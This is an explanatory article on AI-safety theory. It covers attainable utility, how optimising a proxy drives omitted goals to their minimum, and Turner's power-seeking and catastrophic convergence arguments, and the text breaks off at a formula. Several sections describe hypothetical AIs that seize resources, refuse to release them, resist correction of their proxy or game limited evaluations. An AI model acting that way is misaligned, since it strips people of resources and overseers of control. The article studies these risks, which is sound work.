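# How optimising for some human goals affects the attainability of others

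## What does it mean for a goal to become less attainable?

In research on AI safety, the *attainable utility* of a goal is the expected value that an agent could achieve for that goal by pursuing it from its present situation. The agent may be a person, a company, a robot or a piece of software. Alexander Turner developed the idea in his doctoral work at Oregon State University while studying how AI systems come to have bad side effects.

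A system that strongly optimises for one goal can harm another in two ways. It may do nothing towards the other goal, in which case people can change the instructions and still get what they wanted, only later. Or it may destroy or lock away something the other goal depended on, and then new instructions come too late. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) illustrates the difference with a robotic assistant in a factory. If a mistake in its instructions sends the robot to the wrong place, the designers correct the mistake and lose a little time. If the mistake leads it to break an expensive machine, correcting the instructions doesn't repair the machine. Every product that needed the machine is now harder to make, possibly including the one the designers wanted.

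### Goals, policies and proxies

The theory treats a goal as a function that assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that better meet the goal. "Keep the vase intact" might score 1 for every minute the vase stands and 0 for every minute after it breaks. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each situation it might meet. *Expected value* is the average score, weighted by probability. For example, a plan with a 70% chance of scoring 10 and a 30% chance of scoring 0 has an expected value of 7.

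Hardly anyone can write down everything they want as a function of this kind. Instead, an AI system gets a *proxy* from its designers or learns one in training. A proxy is an objective that stands in for what people want. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Turner described the usual proxy as a partial goal, such as crossing a room or making widgets, that doesn't cover whether the system breaks things or gets in anyone's way. An *omitted goal* is anything people value that the proxy leaves out.

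How much an omission matters depends on the system's optimisation strength, meaning how thoroughly it searches for high-scoring options and carries them out. *Narrow optimisation* is the strong pursuit of a proxy that covers only some of people's goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of Facebook, which uses machine learning to maximise engagement and lower the chance that a user leaves the site. That objective does not include the user's sleep.

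Attainable utility needs a scoring function only for a particular goal, not for everything a person wants. "How well could this wall be painted blue, starting from here?" is a sensible question even if no function captures all that the wall's owner cares about. Two doubts that Turner has raised about scoring functions therefore do little to undermine this use of them. On AXRP, he pointed out that people trivially maximise *some* function, namely the one that gives 1 to the actual history of the universe and 0 to every other history. That function explains nothing, and he did not think that richer ones describe people well either. He has also warned readers of his earlier posts against treating a training reward as the trained system's goal, since rewards adjust behaviour during training and the system need not end up pursuing them.

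The mathematics comes from the theory of sequential decisions. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, separate the value of a goal under one particular policy from its value under the best policy. For a goal $R$, a starting state $s$ and a policy $\pi$, the first of these is

$$V_R^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots\right]$$

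where $s_0, s_1, s_2$ are the states the agent passes through, beginning with $s$, and the discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. The second is the highest such value that any policy reaches:

$$V_R^{*}(s) = \max_{\pi} V_R^{\pi}(s)$$

The *Conservative Agency* paper equates this optimal value with attainable utility.

Turner's smallest illustration has four points in a row, A, B, C and D, and an agent that can move to a neighbouring point at each step. Suppose the agent is at C, the discount rate is 0.9, and the goal is to be at D, with a reward of 1 for each step spent there. The agent can reach D in one step and stay, so the attainable utility is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9. If it moves to B instead, D is two steps away, so the series starts at 0.81 and the total falls to 8.1. The same move raises the attainable utility of being at B from 9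 to 10. If a door locks behind the agent when it enters B, the attainable utility of being at D drops to zero.

### Served, servable and within people's reach

Discussions of AI harm often conflate quantities that this notation distinguishes. Suppose an AI follows a policy $\pi_X$ built for goal X, and Y is another goal. The *realised value* of Y, $V_Y^{\pi_X}(s)$, is how well Y fares under that policy. The *AI's attainable utility* for Y, $V_Y^{*}(s)$, is how well Y would fare if the AI switched to the best policy for Y. *People's attainable utility* for Y is the best they could do for Y through their own actions, given how the AI responds. The AI's abilities count among people's means only if it does what they ask, because asking is then one of those actions.

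Realised value can never exceed the AI's attainable utility, $V_Y^{*}(s)$, because the best policy is at least as good as the current one. Correcting the objective can recover the gap between realised value and attainable utility, but it cannot recover what is lost when $V_Y^{*}(s)$ itself falls, which is why the broken machine is worse than the wasted trip.

Suppose an AI holds a budget of 10 units, and each unit spent on a goal yields one unit of value for that goal. People have no other resources, and at first the AI takes requests. It then spends all 10 units on X. How attainable Y is after that depends on whether the spending can be reversed and, if it can, whether the AI will reverse it.

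| Situation | Realised value of X | Realised value of Y | AI's attainable utility for Y | People's attainable utility for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any spending | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Reversible, and the AI will reassign the money | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Irreversible | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversible, but the AI will not release the money | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In each of the last three rows, the results are 10 for X and 0 for Y, so a reader can't tell from the results alone whether Y has only been neglected or can no longer be achieved. If the AI will reassign the money, people who care about Y have lost only time, but if the spending is irreversible, nobody can do anything for Y, even if the AI is willing.

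The last row is easy to miss because the AI could still serve Y in full, so a measure of the AI's own abilities shows no loss, yet people can get nothing. Turner gives a similar example with two people and a settlement. One of them seizes the settlement, fortifies it and hires guards. The new occupant still has every option, including moving out and letting the former owner back in. The former owner has almost no options, and the occupant's ability to be generous doesn't help because the occupant means to keep the former owner out.

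Real cases fall between the rows of the table. If there is a 30% chance that the AI will hand over all the money on request, people's attainable utility for Y is 3. If reversal recovers only 8 of the 10 units, attainable utility for Y is 8 for the AI, and also 8 for people if the AI complies. Attainable utilities also cannot be added across goals. Before any spending, X and Y were both at 10, although there were only 10 units to spend between them. Each figure is calculated as if all the money goes to that one goal, so high figures for every goal do not mean that all of them can be met together.

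Anyone who designs a safeguard must choose whether to track the AI's ability to achieve goals or people's. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises changes in the AI's own ability to achieve other goals. It tracks the AI's ability largely because people's range of possible actions is so hard to write down. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* has since extended AUP. Non-obstruction, which tracks people's ability, is the property that switching the AI on leaves people no less able to achieve any goal in a given set.

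### Impact as a change in what one can get

Turner reached these definitions by asking why some events feel like a big deal. In *Reframing Impact*, a series of posts written under his forum name, TurnTrout (2019), he argues that an event has impact on someone when it changes how well that person can get what they want.

He once held the rival view that impact depends on how much the physical world changes. His counterexample is that rearranging stars nobody will ever reach would be an enormous physical change but would make no difference to anyone's life. Losing one's keys, by contrast, moves only a few grams of metal and can ruin a day. He also asks the reader to imagine getting a $20,000 bonus, first with no idea what anything is made of and then with ordinary knowledge restored. The bonus seems to matter just as much either way, which would be odd if people sensed impact by tallying changes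 to objects and particles.

Some impacts depend on what an agent values. Turner imagines robots that care only about collections of pebbles. If all the pebbles on their planet turned to obsidian, it would be a calamity for the robots but would hardly matter to a human visitor. He calls this value impact. An asteroid hitting the planet would be bad for almost any agent living there, because dead agents can't collect pebbles or pursue any other goal. He calls this objective impact. It is the more useful concept for AI safety, because designers can hope to guard against objective impact without first working out exactly what people value.

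In the comments on one of the posts, *Attainable Utility Theory*, a reader who objected struggled to see how the central claim could avoid being a tautology. Turner agreed that it was one, but replied that almost all earlier writing on impact had overlooked it and gone straight to keeping vases unbroken and surroundings undisturbed. This is a fair defence of a definition, but we can't predict anything about what an AI will do from the definition alone.

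Another reader brought up a taxi driver who has no preference between destinations. The passenger's choice of address changes everything the driver does for the next half hour but does not change the driver's attainable utility. Turner answered that the driver has learned something but has not been affected in the sense Turner meant. A third objection involved the vaporisation of a distant planet on which joy and suffering cancel out exactly. The commenter felt that this was a big deal even though it did not change what anyone could achieve. Turner said he did not feel that way. Two people's reports of their feelings cannot settle what "impact" ordinarily means, but designers of AI systems hardly need to settle it, since they want to prevent the loss of ability.

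Turner's account of the feeling concerns what people *believe* they can get, and this complication carries over to AI. A manager who wrongly thinks that the 10 units are gone for good will feel a loss of 10 when nothing has been lost, while one who wrongly trusts the AI to return them will feel no loss.

### The attainable utility landscape

The attainability of one goal rarely changes alone, so TurnTrout pictures the attainable utilities of many goals side by side. The goals lie along the horizontal axis, in any order, and the height above each one shows how well a particular agent could achieve it from its current situation. The resulting line is that agent's *attainable utility landscape*. Cultivating the soil raises a settler's point for farming, while polluting the river lowers the point for drinking water. Each agent has its own landscape, so when the sea floods a forest, the point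 for survival there falls for deer and rises for fish.

Turner proved that, for model worlds with finitely many states and no chance events, the landscape and the rules by which actions change the world contain the same information, apart from the labels. Turner and colleagues call the landscape's average height *power*. They define it as an agent's average ability to achieve goals drawn from some range, adjusted for the score of the starting state, which the agent cannot control. If each state's score is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a single state has power 1/2. An agent that can choose freely between two states, and stay in the better one, has power 2/3, because the higher of two random numbers is on average 2/3.

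Turner has sketched a graph of how well people could achieve different goals, and how he expects a narrow optimiser to change this. His example is a hypothetical AI that makes as many paperclips as it can. Before anyone switches it on, the line is fairly level because people could do moderately well at most goals if they tried. Afterwards, the line has a tall spike at paperclips and is almost at zero elsewhere. The sketch is based on an argument and contains no measurements.

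In a 2016 passage quoted by Turner and colleagues, Amodei and colleagues point out that an objective covering only one aspect of the environment may implicitly give everything else no value, so even a tiny gain on the task can justify major disruption. In the budget example, if the tenth unit would add only 0.001 to X, a strong optimiser for X would still spend it, while a weak one might stop at six units and leave four for Y. Because resources are limited, whatever the optimiser uses is unavailable for other goals. Turner recalls a thought experiment by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine set to prove a mathematical conjecture turns the whole Earth into computing equipment. The machine may know that people would object, but leaving them anything for other purposes would lower its chance of finding the proof. Turner put forward a strong form of this expectation as a conjecture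 in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* in February 2020.

In many cases the effect may be less dramatic, because abilities often rise together. A road built for one purpose serves others, and Turner remarked on the AXRP podcast that making an agent faster probably helps it with two quite different tasks. An AI that gathers money and computers to achieve X may well increase its own ability to achieve almost any other goal. The predicted collapse is therefore in what people can achieve, and it depends on the AI taking resources they would have used or keeping those resources from them.

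A small drop in attainability is not a cause for concern either. Turner proved, again for simple model worlds, that opportunity cost exists wherever an agent has more than one possible future, so any agent with a real choice will at some point make one goal easier to reach and another harder. When the agent stepped from C to B, the attainable utility of being at D fell from 9 to 8.1, but the agent could still have reached D by going back two steps, so the loss would have been serious only if the door had been locked.

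## When does serving only some goals leave people worse off overall?

An AI that serves some goals and neglects others can still leave people better off if the goals it serves gain more than the others lose. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model to work out when the losses outweigh the gains. The model measures the overall value realised across all of a person's goals, so it shows how much harm neglect can do even if no goal becomes permanently unachievable.

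### One person, one robot and limited resources

The model has a person, who stands for any designer, and a robot, which stands for any AI system. The person cares about $L$ features of the world, which the paper calls attributes, and each attribute has a numerical level. A state of the world is a list of all the levels, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and $U(s)$ is the person's total utility in that state. More of any attribute is better if the others stay the same. The person can change the world only through the robot.

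Limited resources prevent the robot from raising every attribute at once. A constraint function $C(s)$ measures the resources a state uses, and the robot can only reach states where $C(s) \leq 0$. Raising any attribute uses more resources, and lowering it frees some. No attribute can fall below its lower bound $b_i$.

The person gives the robot a proxy that includes only $J$ of the $L$ attributes, where $J < L$. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of the model, Neth (2026) calls this a *subset proxy* because it leaves out at least one goal. The robot then changes the world step by step, and its proxy score approaches the highest that any feasible state allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the robot works, so their main results apply to any method of optimisation.

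### Why omitted goals fall to their minimum

If a robot's changes settle down to a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in that state (Theorem 1 in the paper).

To prove this, suppose the robot has settled on a state in which an omitted attribute, say the diversity of content on a website, is still above its minimum. Lowering diversity slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy score, which doesn't include diversity. The robot could then raise the score by spending those resources on an attribute that the proxy does include. So the original state did not maximise the proxy score, and the robot could not have settled there. The same reasoning applies to every omitted attribute that is above its minimum.

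In this argument, the robot reduces diversity only because diversity uses resources that could raise the score. The proof therefore depends on every omitted attribute competing with the proxy for resources, which isn't always true. If contented users stay longer on a website and see more advertisements, a robot that maximises revenue has a reason to keep them contented, even though contentment isn't part of the proxy.

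The theorem also does not show that people lose overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state may even be optimal. Neth adds that the result concerns only the long run, because working out how quickly the omitted attributes fall requires further assumptions about the route the robot takes.

### A content recommender in numbers

The paper's example is a system that ranks content for a website's users. Its designer cares about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four. User attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designer builds the proxy from revenue and engagement only.

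In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's graph of the outcome, utility rises, levels off and then falls. The numbers given here for this example are calculated from their formulas and do not appear in the paper. In these calculations, all four attributes are non-negative and the proxy is the plain sum of revenue and engagement.

Suppose the site starts with a simple chronological ranking, at (1, 1, 7, 7), which is good for diversity and well-being but earns little. The table shows one route the robot could take from there. Every state in the table uses all 100 units of the constraint.

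| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | Total utility | Sensitivity of revenue and engagement | Sensitivity of diversity and well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0.07 | no finite value |

The last two columns explain the rise and fall. The paper defines the *sensitivity* of an attribute as

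$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

which is roughly the utility that people gain when one more unit of resources goes to that attribute. In this example it equals $1/(2s_i)$, so an attribute is most worth improving when it is low. At the start, a unit of resources does seven times as much good in revenue as it does in diversity, and the robot's transfers help people. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal and utility reaches 20, the most that the constraint allows. After that, each transfer takes more from people than it gives them, but the proxy score still rises, so the robot continues. By the final stretch, it gives up the last 2 units of diversity and well-being for about 0.14 units of revenue and engagement.

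Suppose the site begins at (5, 5, 1, 1) instead, with a utility of 12. The robot ends in the same state as before, worth 14.1, so people gain 2.1 even though diversity and well-being have disappeared. This site was using only 52 of its 100 units and had little diversity or well-being to lose. In this example, people end up worse off whenever the initial utility is above 14.1.

Whether people are worse off also depends on the baseline. Neth defines *ideal proxy loss* as the gap between the best feasible state and the one the robot produces, and *actual proxy loss* as the gap between the starting state and the one the robot produces. The ideal loss is 5.9 whether the robot starts from (1, 1, 7, 7) or (5, 5, 1, 1), but the actual loss is 1.9 from the first state and −2.1, a gain, from the second.

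Including more goals in the proxy helps in this example. Final utility is 10 when the proxy includes only one of the four attributes and 17.3 when it sums three, compared with the first site's starting utility of 16.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the loss can be as large as one likes, whichever goals the designer includes. The paper calls optimisation *$u$-costly* if, as the proxy score approaches its maximum, the person's utility is certain to end up at $u$ or below. The theorem states that two things are equivalent:

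- For every utility level $u$, the set of states with $C(s) \leq 0$ and $U(s) \geq u$ is compact.
- For every $u$, every continuous and increasing subset proxy and every omitted attribute $k$, there is a threshold $B$ such that optimisation is $u$-costly if $b_k$ is below $B$.

A set is *compact*, in this setting, if it includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Compactness therefore means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than $u$, so no exchange of one attribute for another can go on forever without hurting people. The threshold specifies how low the omitted attribute must be able to go. If the attribute reaches its minimum early, the robot has to stop before the damage is severe.

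Neth gives an example with two attributes that shows how the outcome depends on the lower bound. Happiness is $x$, beauty is $y$, utility is $x + y$, and the constraint is $2^x + 2^y \leq 20$. The robot maximises a proxy that includes only happiness. If beauty can't fall below 0, the robot ends with happiness of about 4.25 and no beauty, for a utility of 4.25. That is a loss for people who began at (3, 3) and a small gain for people who began at (2, 2). By the same formula, a lower bound of −2 for beauty gives a final utility of 2.3, which is a loss from either starting point. A bound of −10 gives −5.7, and utility keeps falling without limit as the bound is lowered.

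The proof that compactness leads to this result resembles the proof of Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that, among the states worth at least $u$ to people, one has the highest proxy score. If the omitted attribute can fall further, the robot can beat that score by lowering that attribute a little more. The highest-scoring states therefore all lie outside this group, and a robot that keeps raising its score eventually leaves the group and never returns.

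Compactness fails in another of Neth's examples, where the constraint is $x + y \leq 5$, utility is $x + 2y$ and the proxy is $y$. For each unit of $x$ the robot gives up, it gains a unit of $y$, which people value twice as much, however far the exchange goes. Utility ends at 10 if $x$ can fall to 0, and at 20 if $x$ can fall to −10. In both cases the omitted goal falls as low as it can, and people are as well off as they can be. A proxy that included only $x$ would have been bad for them, but the theorem's conclusion is that *every* subset proxy causes a loss, so one harmless proxy is enough to make it false here.

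Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions that together ensure compactness. The sensitivity of each attribute must never rise as the attribute grows, and it must tend towards zero. Raising an attribute by one unit must always cost at least some fixed amount. Each attribute must also contribute to utility and cost independently of the others. This last condition is hard to meet, since many goals interact. For instance, money is worth less to someone too ill to spend it.

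The recommender example does not fit Theorem 2 as well as the paper claims. The theorem requires that lowering an attribute always frees resources, but the recommender's constraint uses squares, so pushing diversity below zero would use resources. The robot would therefore stop at zero even if the lower bound were far below it. The example shows a net loss for people who start high enough, but the final loss has a limit.

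### Is compactness the right condition?

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail. It is too weak because it does not imply that anyone ends up worse off. Even though compactness held, people who began at (2, 2) gained slightly from the robot because beauty could fall no lower than 0.

The compactness condition is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a floor. If nothing can be worse than, say, everyone being dead, then every feasible state is at or above that floor. The set of these states stretches downwards forever, so it is not compact. Neth illustrates this by passing the happiness-and-beauty utility through an S-shaped function that squeezes all values between 0 and 1. Compactness no longer holds, even though the new function ranks every state as before, the robot acts as before, and people who began at (3, 3) still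 end up worse off.

In defence of Theorem 2, its conclusion is that utility can become *arbitrarily* low, which is obviously impossible if utility has a floor. But people also care about losses that stop somewhere, and for those Neth is right that compactness asks for too much. He proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state that is best for people, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum.
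- **Actual Balance:** at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today.

Combined with Theorem 1, Minimal Balance implies that the robot's final state is not the best one for people. Actual Balance implies that it is worse than the state they started in. Neither condition depends on the exact numbers the utility function assigns, so compressing the utility scale doesn't affect whether they hold.

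The recommender satisfies Minimal Balance, because its best state is (5, 5, 5, 5). But Actual Balance fails at (1, 1, 7, 7), which has a utility of 16, because utility would be 17.3 if diversity fell to zero and the other three attributes were each at 5.77. The same is true with well-being in place of diversity. The robot still leaves people worse off from there, so Actual Balance is sufficient for a loss but not necessary. A weaker condition is enough: the starting state must be better than every feasible state in which *all* the omitted attributes are at their minimum.

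However, given Theorem 1, the weaker condition nearly restates the conclusion. Mathematics can't establish whether the condition holds in a real case, since that depends on how good things are now and how bad they would be with the omitted goals at their lowest possible level. Neth thinks the world is usually well-rounded enough to meet it. He imagines an academic department that maximises its number of publications. Its papers currently have some significance, and no number of insignificant papers would make up for losing that. This is persuasive where the omitted goals are already fairly well met, but less so for a site that begins at (5, 5, 1, 1).

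### Holding the omitted goals fixed

As one remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider forbidding the robot from changing any attribute the proxy omits. The proxy then scores the attributes it includes exactly as the person would, with the omitted ones at their present levels. Their Proposition 2 states that the proxy score and true utility are equal under this restriction, so any rise in the score is a real gain.

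The size of the gain depends on how many resources are free. At (5, 5, 1, 1), the robot can raise revenue and engagement to 7 each without touching diversity or well-being. Utility reaches 16, compared with 14.1 when the robot has no restriction. At (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units, and the restriction protects all 98, so the robot can't improve anything, even though a state with a utility of 20 is available.

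To use this remedy, a designer also has to protect attributes that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult and mention impact measures, which penalise changes to the world in general, as early attempts.

Holding fixed every attribute that the proxy doesn't mention could be harmful even if a robot did it perfectly, according to a reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) in the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. If a tree is growing near the robot and the proxy doesn't mention the tree's height, the robot would have to keep cutting the tree to hold its height fixed. The remedy works only where the robot is the sole source of change, and the reviewer thought that holding attributes fixed was often undesirable even if it was easy.

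### Updating the proxy

The other remedy is to have the person review, at regular intervals, what has happened so far and then keep the proxy, replace it or turn the robot off.

This guarantees nothing if the robot can behave as badly as the proxy allows. In Proposition 3, a person wants the best guaranteed outcome and so plans for the worst robot. That robot might raise an attribute the proxy includes at a tiny rate $\varepsilon$ and lower one it omits at the huge rate $1/\varepsilon$. Its proxy score rises, but running it for any length of time can leave people worse off. The person's best choice is therefore to turn the robot off immediately, for a gain of zero.

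To get a better guarantee, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an *efficient* robot, one that doesn't waste resources. For example, it lowers diversity only if raising the proxy score requires the freed resources. More exactly, no feasible state other than the one it reaches would have at least as high a proxy score while changing no attribute more and at least one attribute less.

Theorem 3 gives a rule for choosing the attributes. If the proxy contains the $J$ most sensitive attributes and values them as the person does, then any rise in the score within some neighbourhood of the current state is also a rise in true utility. This is because an efficient robot moves resources from the omitted attributes to the mentioned ones, and small transfers help if the mentioned ones are where resources do the most good. At (1, 1, 7, 7), the two most sensitive attributes are revenue and engagement, so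 the designer's original proxy was a good choice there, but it became a bad one after (5, 5, 5, 5).

The person therefore has to intervene in time. Proposition 4 guarantees improvement if the robot can't leave the safe neighbourhood between checks. Someone who checks on the recommender when it reaches (5, 5, 5, 5) can stop it with utility at 20, but if they wait until it reaches (7, 7, 1, 1), utility will have fallen back to its starting value of 16.

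Even with frequent checks, the guarantee may stop applying before people reach the best state, because it requires the $J$ attributes mentioned in the proxy to be strictly more sensitive than all the others. Suppose the recommender is at (4, 4, 4, 7.2), with a utility of 19.2, and the proxy can mention two attributes. The first three attributes are equally sensitive, so no two attributes are strictly more sensitive than the rest. Theorem 3 therefore gives no safe proxy, although utility could still rise to 20.

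Proposition 5 overcomes this by combining the remedies. At each check, the person chooses a proxy that contains the most sensitive and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds everything else fixed. If the state were (4, 4, 4, 7.2) and the proxy contained the first and last attributes, the robot would even them out at about 5.8 each and raise utility to 19.7. Repeating this at each check brings the system ever closer to the best feasible state. The result also requires that extra amounts of an attribute never become more valuable or take fewer resources to provide as the amounts grow.

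The combined remedy is also demanding for the person, who has to know how much each attribute matters and how it trades off against the others in order to rank attributes by sensitivity. The reviewer who raised the example of the tree objected that someone who knew the true utility function could give it to the robot. Neth makes a similar objection. Designers use proxies largely because some goals are hard to measure, but the remedy may require them to measure every goal at some point.

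Neth's own suggestion is to let the system optimise a proxy, stop it when things start to get worse, and then look for a better proxy. This requires less knowledge, because people need to know only whether life is getting better or worse. Even that can be hard to tell, since harm may appear late or be caused by something other than the system, such as a natural disaster. People may also turn the system off too late to avoid a loss, and the method doesn't guarantee the best outcome.

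Both versions assume that the robot accepts the new instructions, which lets it move resources back to diversity and well-being. A contributor to the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, found it interesting that the frequency of updates matters even though the changes are reversible. It matters because people bear the losses until the next correction. If the robot refuses correction, people are in the same position as with the AI that would not release its budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore warn that the robot must not hinder the person's ability to change the proxy.

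### How well does the model fit real people and real systems?

The NeurIPS reviewers generally found the mathematics sound, but several doubted the paper's assumptions about human preferences. One saw no justification for assuming that more of every attribute is always better, and no connection with established models of how people choose. Room temperature is a counterexample, since people want it to be comfortable rather than as high as possible. A modeller can often avoid this problem by choosing a different attribute, such as closeness to 20°C, but then it is less obvious that improving the attribute always uses more resources.

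Another reviewer doubted that a fixed list of numbers and a single total could capture what people want in broad tasks, where some preferences are qualitative and some goals can't be ranked against each other. The reviewer also objected that the robot has general abilities, whereas engineers design real systems for narrow tasks and test their objectives. That objection has weakened since 2020 because companies now deploy general-purpose AI agents with access to many tools.

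Giving an agent more tools may also leave more goals out of its evaluation. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) assume that each tool adds at least one aspect of quality that matters, and that many pairs of tools add another because the agent has to combine them properly. If every pair counts, 10 tools give at least 55 aspects and 20 tools give at least 210. An evaluator who can check five aspects per tool would cover at most 50 of the 55 and 100 of the 210. This pattern depends on how many pairs interact, which Wang and Huang assume rather than measure.

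Wang and Huang's model also relaxes the assumption that the robot pursues only the proxy. The agent gives some weight to the evaluation and some to what people actually want, so goals that the evaluation misses get too little effort but not necessarily none. Suppose there are two equally important goals, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only one. If the agent gives half its weight to the evaluation and half to people's real interests, it spends 80% of its effort on the measured goal and 20% on the other. Total value is then about 5% below the best possible. An agent that gave weight only to the evaluation would spend nothing on the unmeasured goal, and total value would be about 29% below the best possible. Wang and Huang present their result as an application of work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that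 workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure.

One reviewer thought that the theorems mostly restated simple intuitions and relied heavily on the assumption of steadily increasing functions. NeurIPS accepted the paper partly because, according to the meta-review that weighed the four reviews, it turned accepted lore into mathematics that others could discuss and build on. The theorems help that discussion by making clear which assumptions a critic has to reject.

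Neth's last reservation is that the model covers only subset proxies. A proxy might instead include every goal but weigh them incorrectly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) gives conditions under which proxies that depend on every attribute can still be catastrophic. Or a proxy might measure something that people don't value for its own sake but that usually accompanies what they do value, as step counts accompany health. Neth shows that Theorem 1 extends to this last case, because its proof doesn't rely on people valuing the attributes in the proxy. If steps and health compete for the same resources, a strong enough optimiser of step counts will drive health to its minimum, however closely the two went together beforehand.

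## Why would pursuing one goal remove the ability to achieve others?

When people correct the proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot can move resources back to the goals it had taken them from. Outside the model, some losses remain after the correction. An AI that pursues one goal may use up or break something that another goal needs, move into a situation from which it can't reach the other goal, or take control of things that people would have used themselves.

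### Irreversible use and closed-off options

On AXRP, Turner described a test in which an agent has to reach a target with a box in the way. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it will stay permanently, or take a slightly longer route around it. Suppose the short route takes four steps, the long one takes six, and reaching the target is worth 1, discounted at 0.9 per step. The short route then scores 0.66 and the long one 0.53. This proxy reward doesn't depend on where the box ends up, so a strong optimiser takes the short route. After that, nobody can achieve a goal that requires the box to be anywhere else.

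Using up a resource works the same way. If an AI burns a tonne of fuel for a slight gain in its proxy score, neither people nor the AI can use that fuel afterwards.

A choice can also put a goal out of reach without consuming or breaking anything. For example, an agent might move down a branching tree without being able to go back up. Every path has three forks with two branches each, so the tree has eight end states. A goal drawn at random can be represented by giving each end state a random score between 0 and 1. At the top of the tree, the best score the agent can reach is on average 8/9, or 0.89. If the agent chooses its path for some unrelated purpose, that average falls to 0.80 after the first fork, 0.67 after the second and 0.50 after the third. By then the agent can reach only one end state, although all eight still exist.

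Turner brought up trees like this in the interview because an agent in one cannot stay where it is. He expects safeguards against side effects to work poorly when an agent must quickly make irreversible choices and the right choice depends on what people really want.

### When the AI gains what people lose

An AI that takes control of resources increases its own abilities while reducing people's, whereas burnt fuel and lost branches reduce both. Suppose people hold 8 units of a resource, an AI they can't direct holds 2, and each unit can produce one unit of value for any goal. If the AI seizes 6 of their units, its attainable utility for any goal rises from 2 to 8, while people's falls from 8 to 2. The AI has destroyed nothing, and anyone who monitored only its abilities would see an improvement for every goal.

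More resources help an AI with almost any goal, whereas breaking a machine helps it only if the machine is in its way. A broken machine may be impossible to repair, but it doesn't resist repair. An AI that has taken resources also has a reason to stop people from recovering them, because it loses whatever they take back.

TurnTrout illustrates the conflict with two agents, Ogre and Giant, whose identical reward functions reward each for its own power. Most of what either agent could do requires resources, so each keeps more power by stopping the other from using them. Similarly, two agents that are each rewarded for drinking coffee would compete for the coffee. Few agents pursue power for its own sake, but TurnTrout thinks the argument applies to most others, because they need the same resources for whatever they do pursue.

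### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner generalises this worry in a conjecture: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." He calls a goal *aligned* if every policy that is optimal for it, and stays optimal as the agent gives more weight to the future, does what people want. A catastrophe for someone is an event that destroys their ability to get what they want.

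He derives the conjecture from two claims. The first is that humanity's long-term attainable utility stays reasonably high as long as people keep control over the future. The second is that, realistically, an agent's only incentive to take that control is to gain power for its own goal. If both are true, an optimal policy that is catastrophic for people is catastrophic because it seeks power.

TurnTrout supports the first claim by arguing that people's ability to create value is less fragile than their values. Human values are easy to get wrong. For example, an AI that had learned all of them except the dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. But people who still have energy, time and skill can usually build something good, because much of what they care about adds up across places and times. After a disaster in one place, they can still improve things in another.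 The argument is more convincing for humanity's prospects as a whole than for any single goal, because someone who wants a particular forest to survive gets little from a good future elsewhere.

TurnTrout allows for exceptions to the conjecture. A goal can be unaligned but harmless if its only optimal policy is to do nothing. An "evil" goal that values harm for its own sake is catastrophic without any need for power. An AI could also set off a nuclear war by mismanaging a power grid. The conjecture concerns a single capable AI acting in the real world or somewhere comparably complex, so a perfect player of noughts and crosses is not a counterexample.

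One commenter objected that the word "catastrophe" doesn't distinguish bad outcomes from worse ones. The commenter argued that an asteroid strike would at least end all torture, and that if someone were about to release an evil AI, releasing a paperclip maximiser first might be better. Turner replied that a catastrophe need not be the worst possible outcome, just as a good outcome need not be the best.

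A more serious difficulty is that the two claims explain what causes catastrophes but do not show that they are common. Leaving people alone might be optimal for an unaligned goal. Ruling that out for most goals requires a reason to think that gaining power helps achieve most goals, and Turner looked for one in mathematics.

### Power and the symmetry argument

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, published at NeurIPS in 2021, contains the main theorems. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as

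$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V_R^{*}(s, \gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

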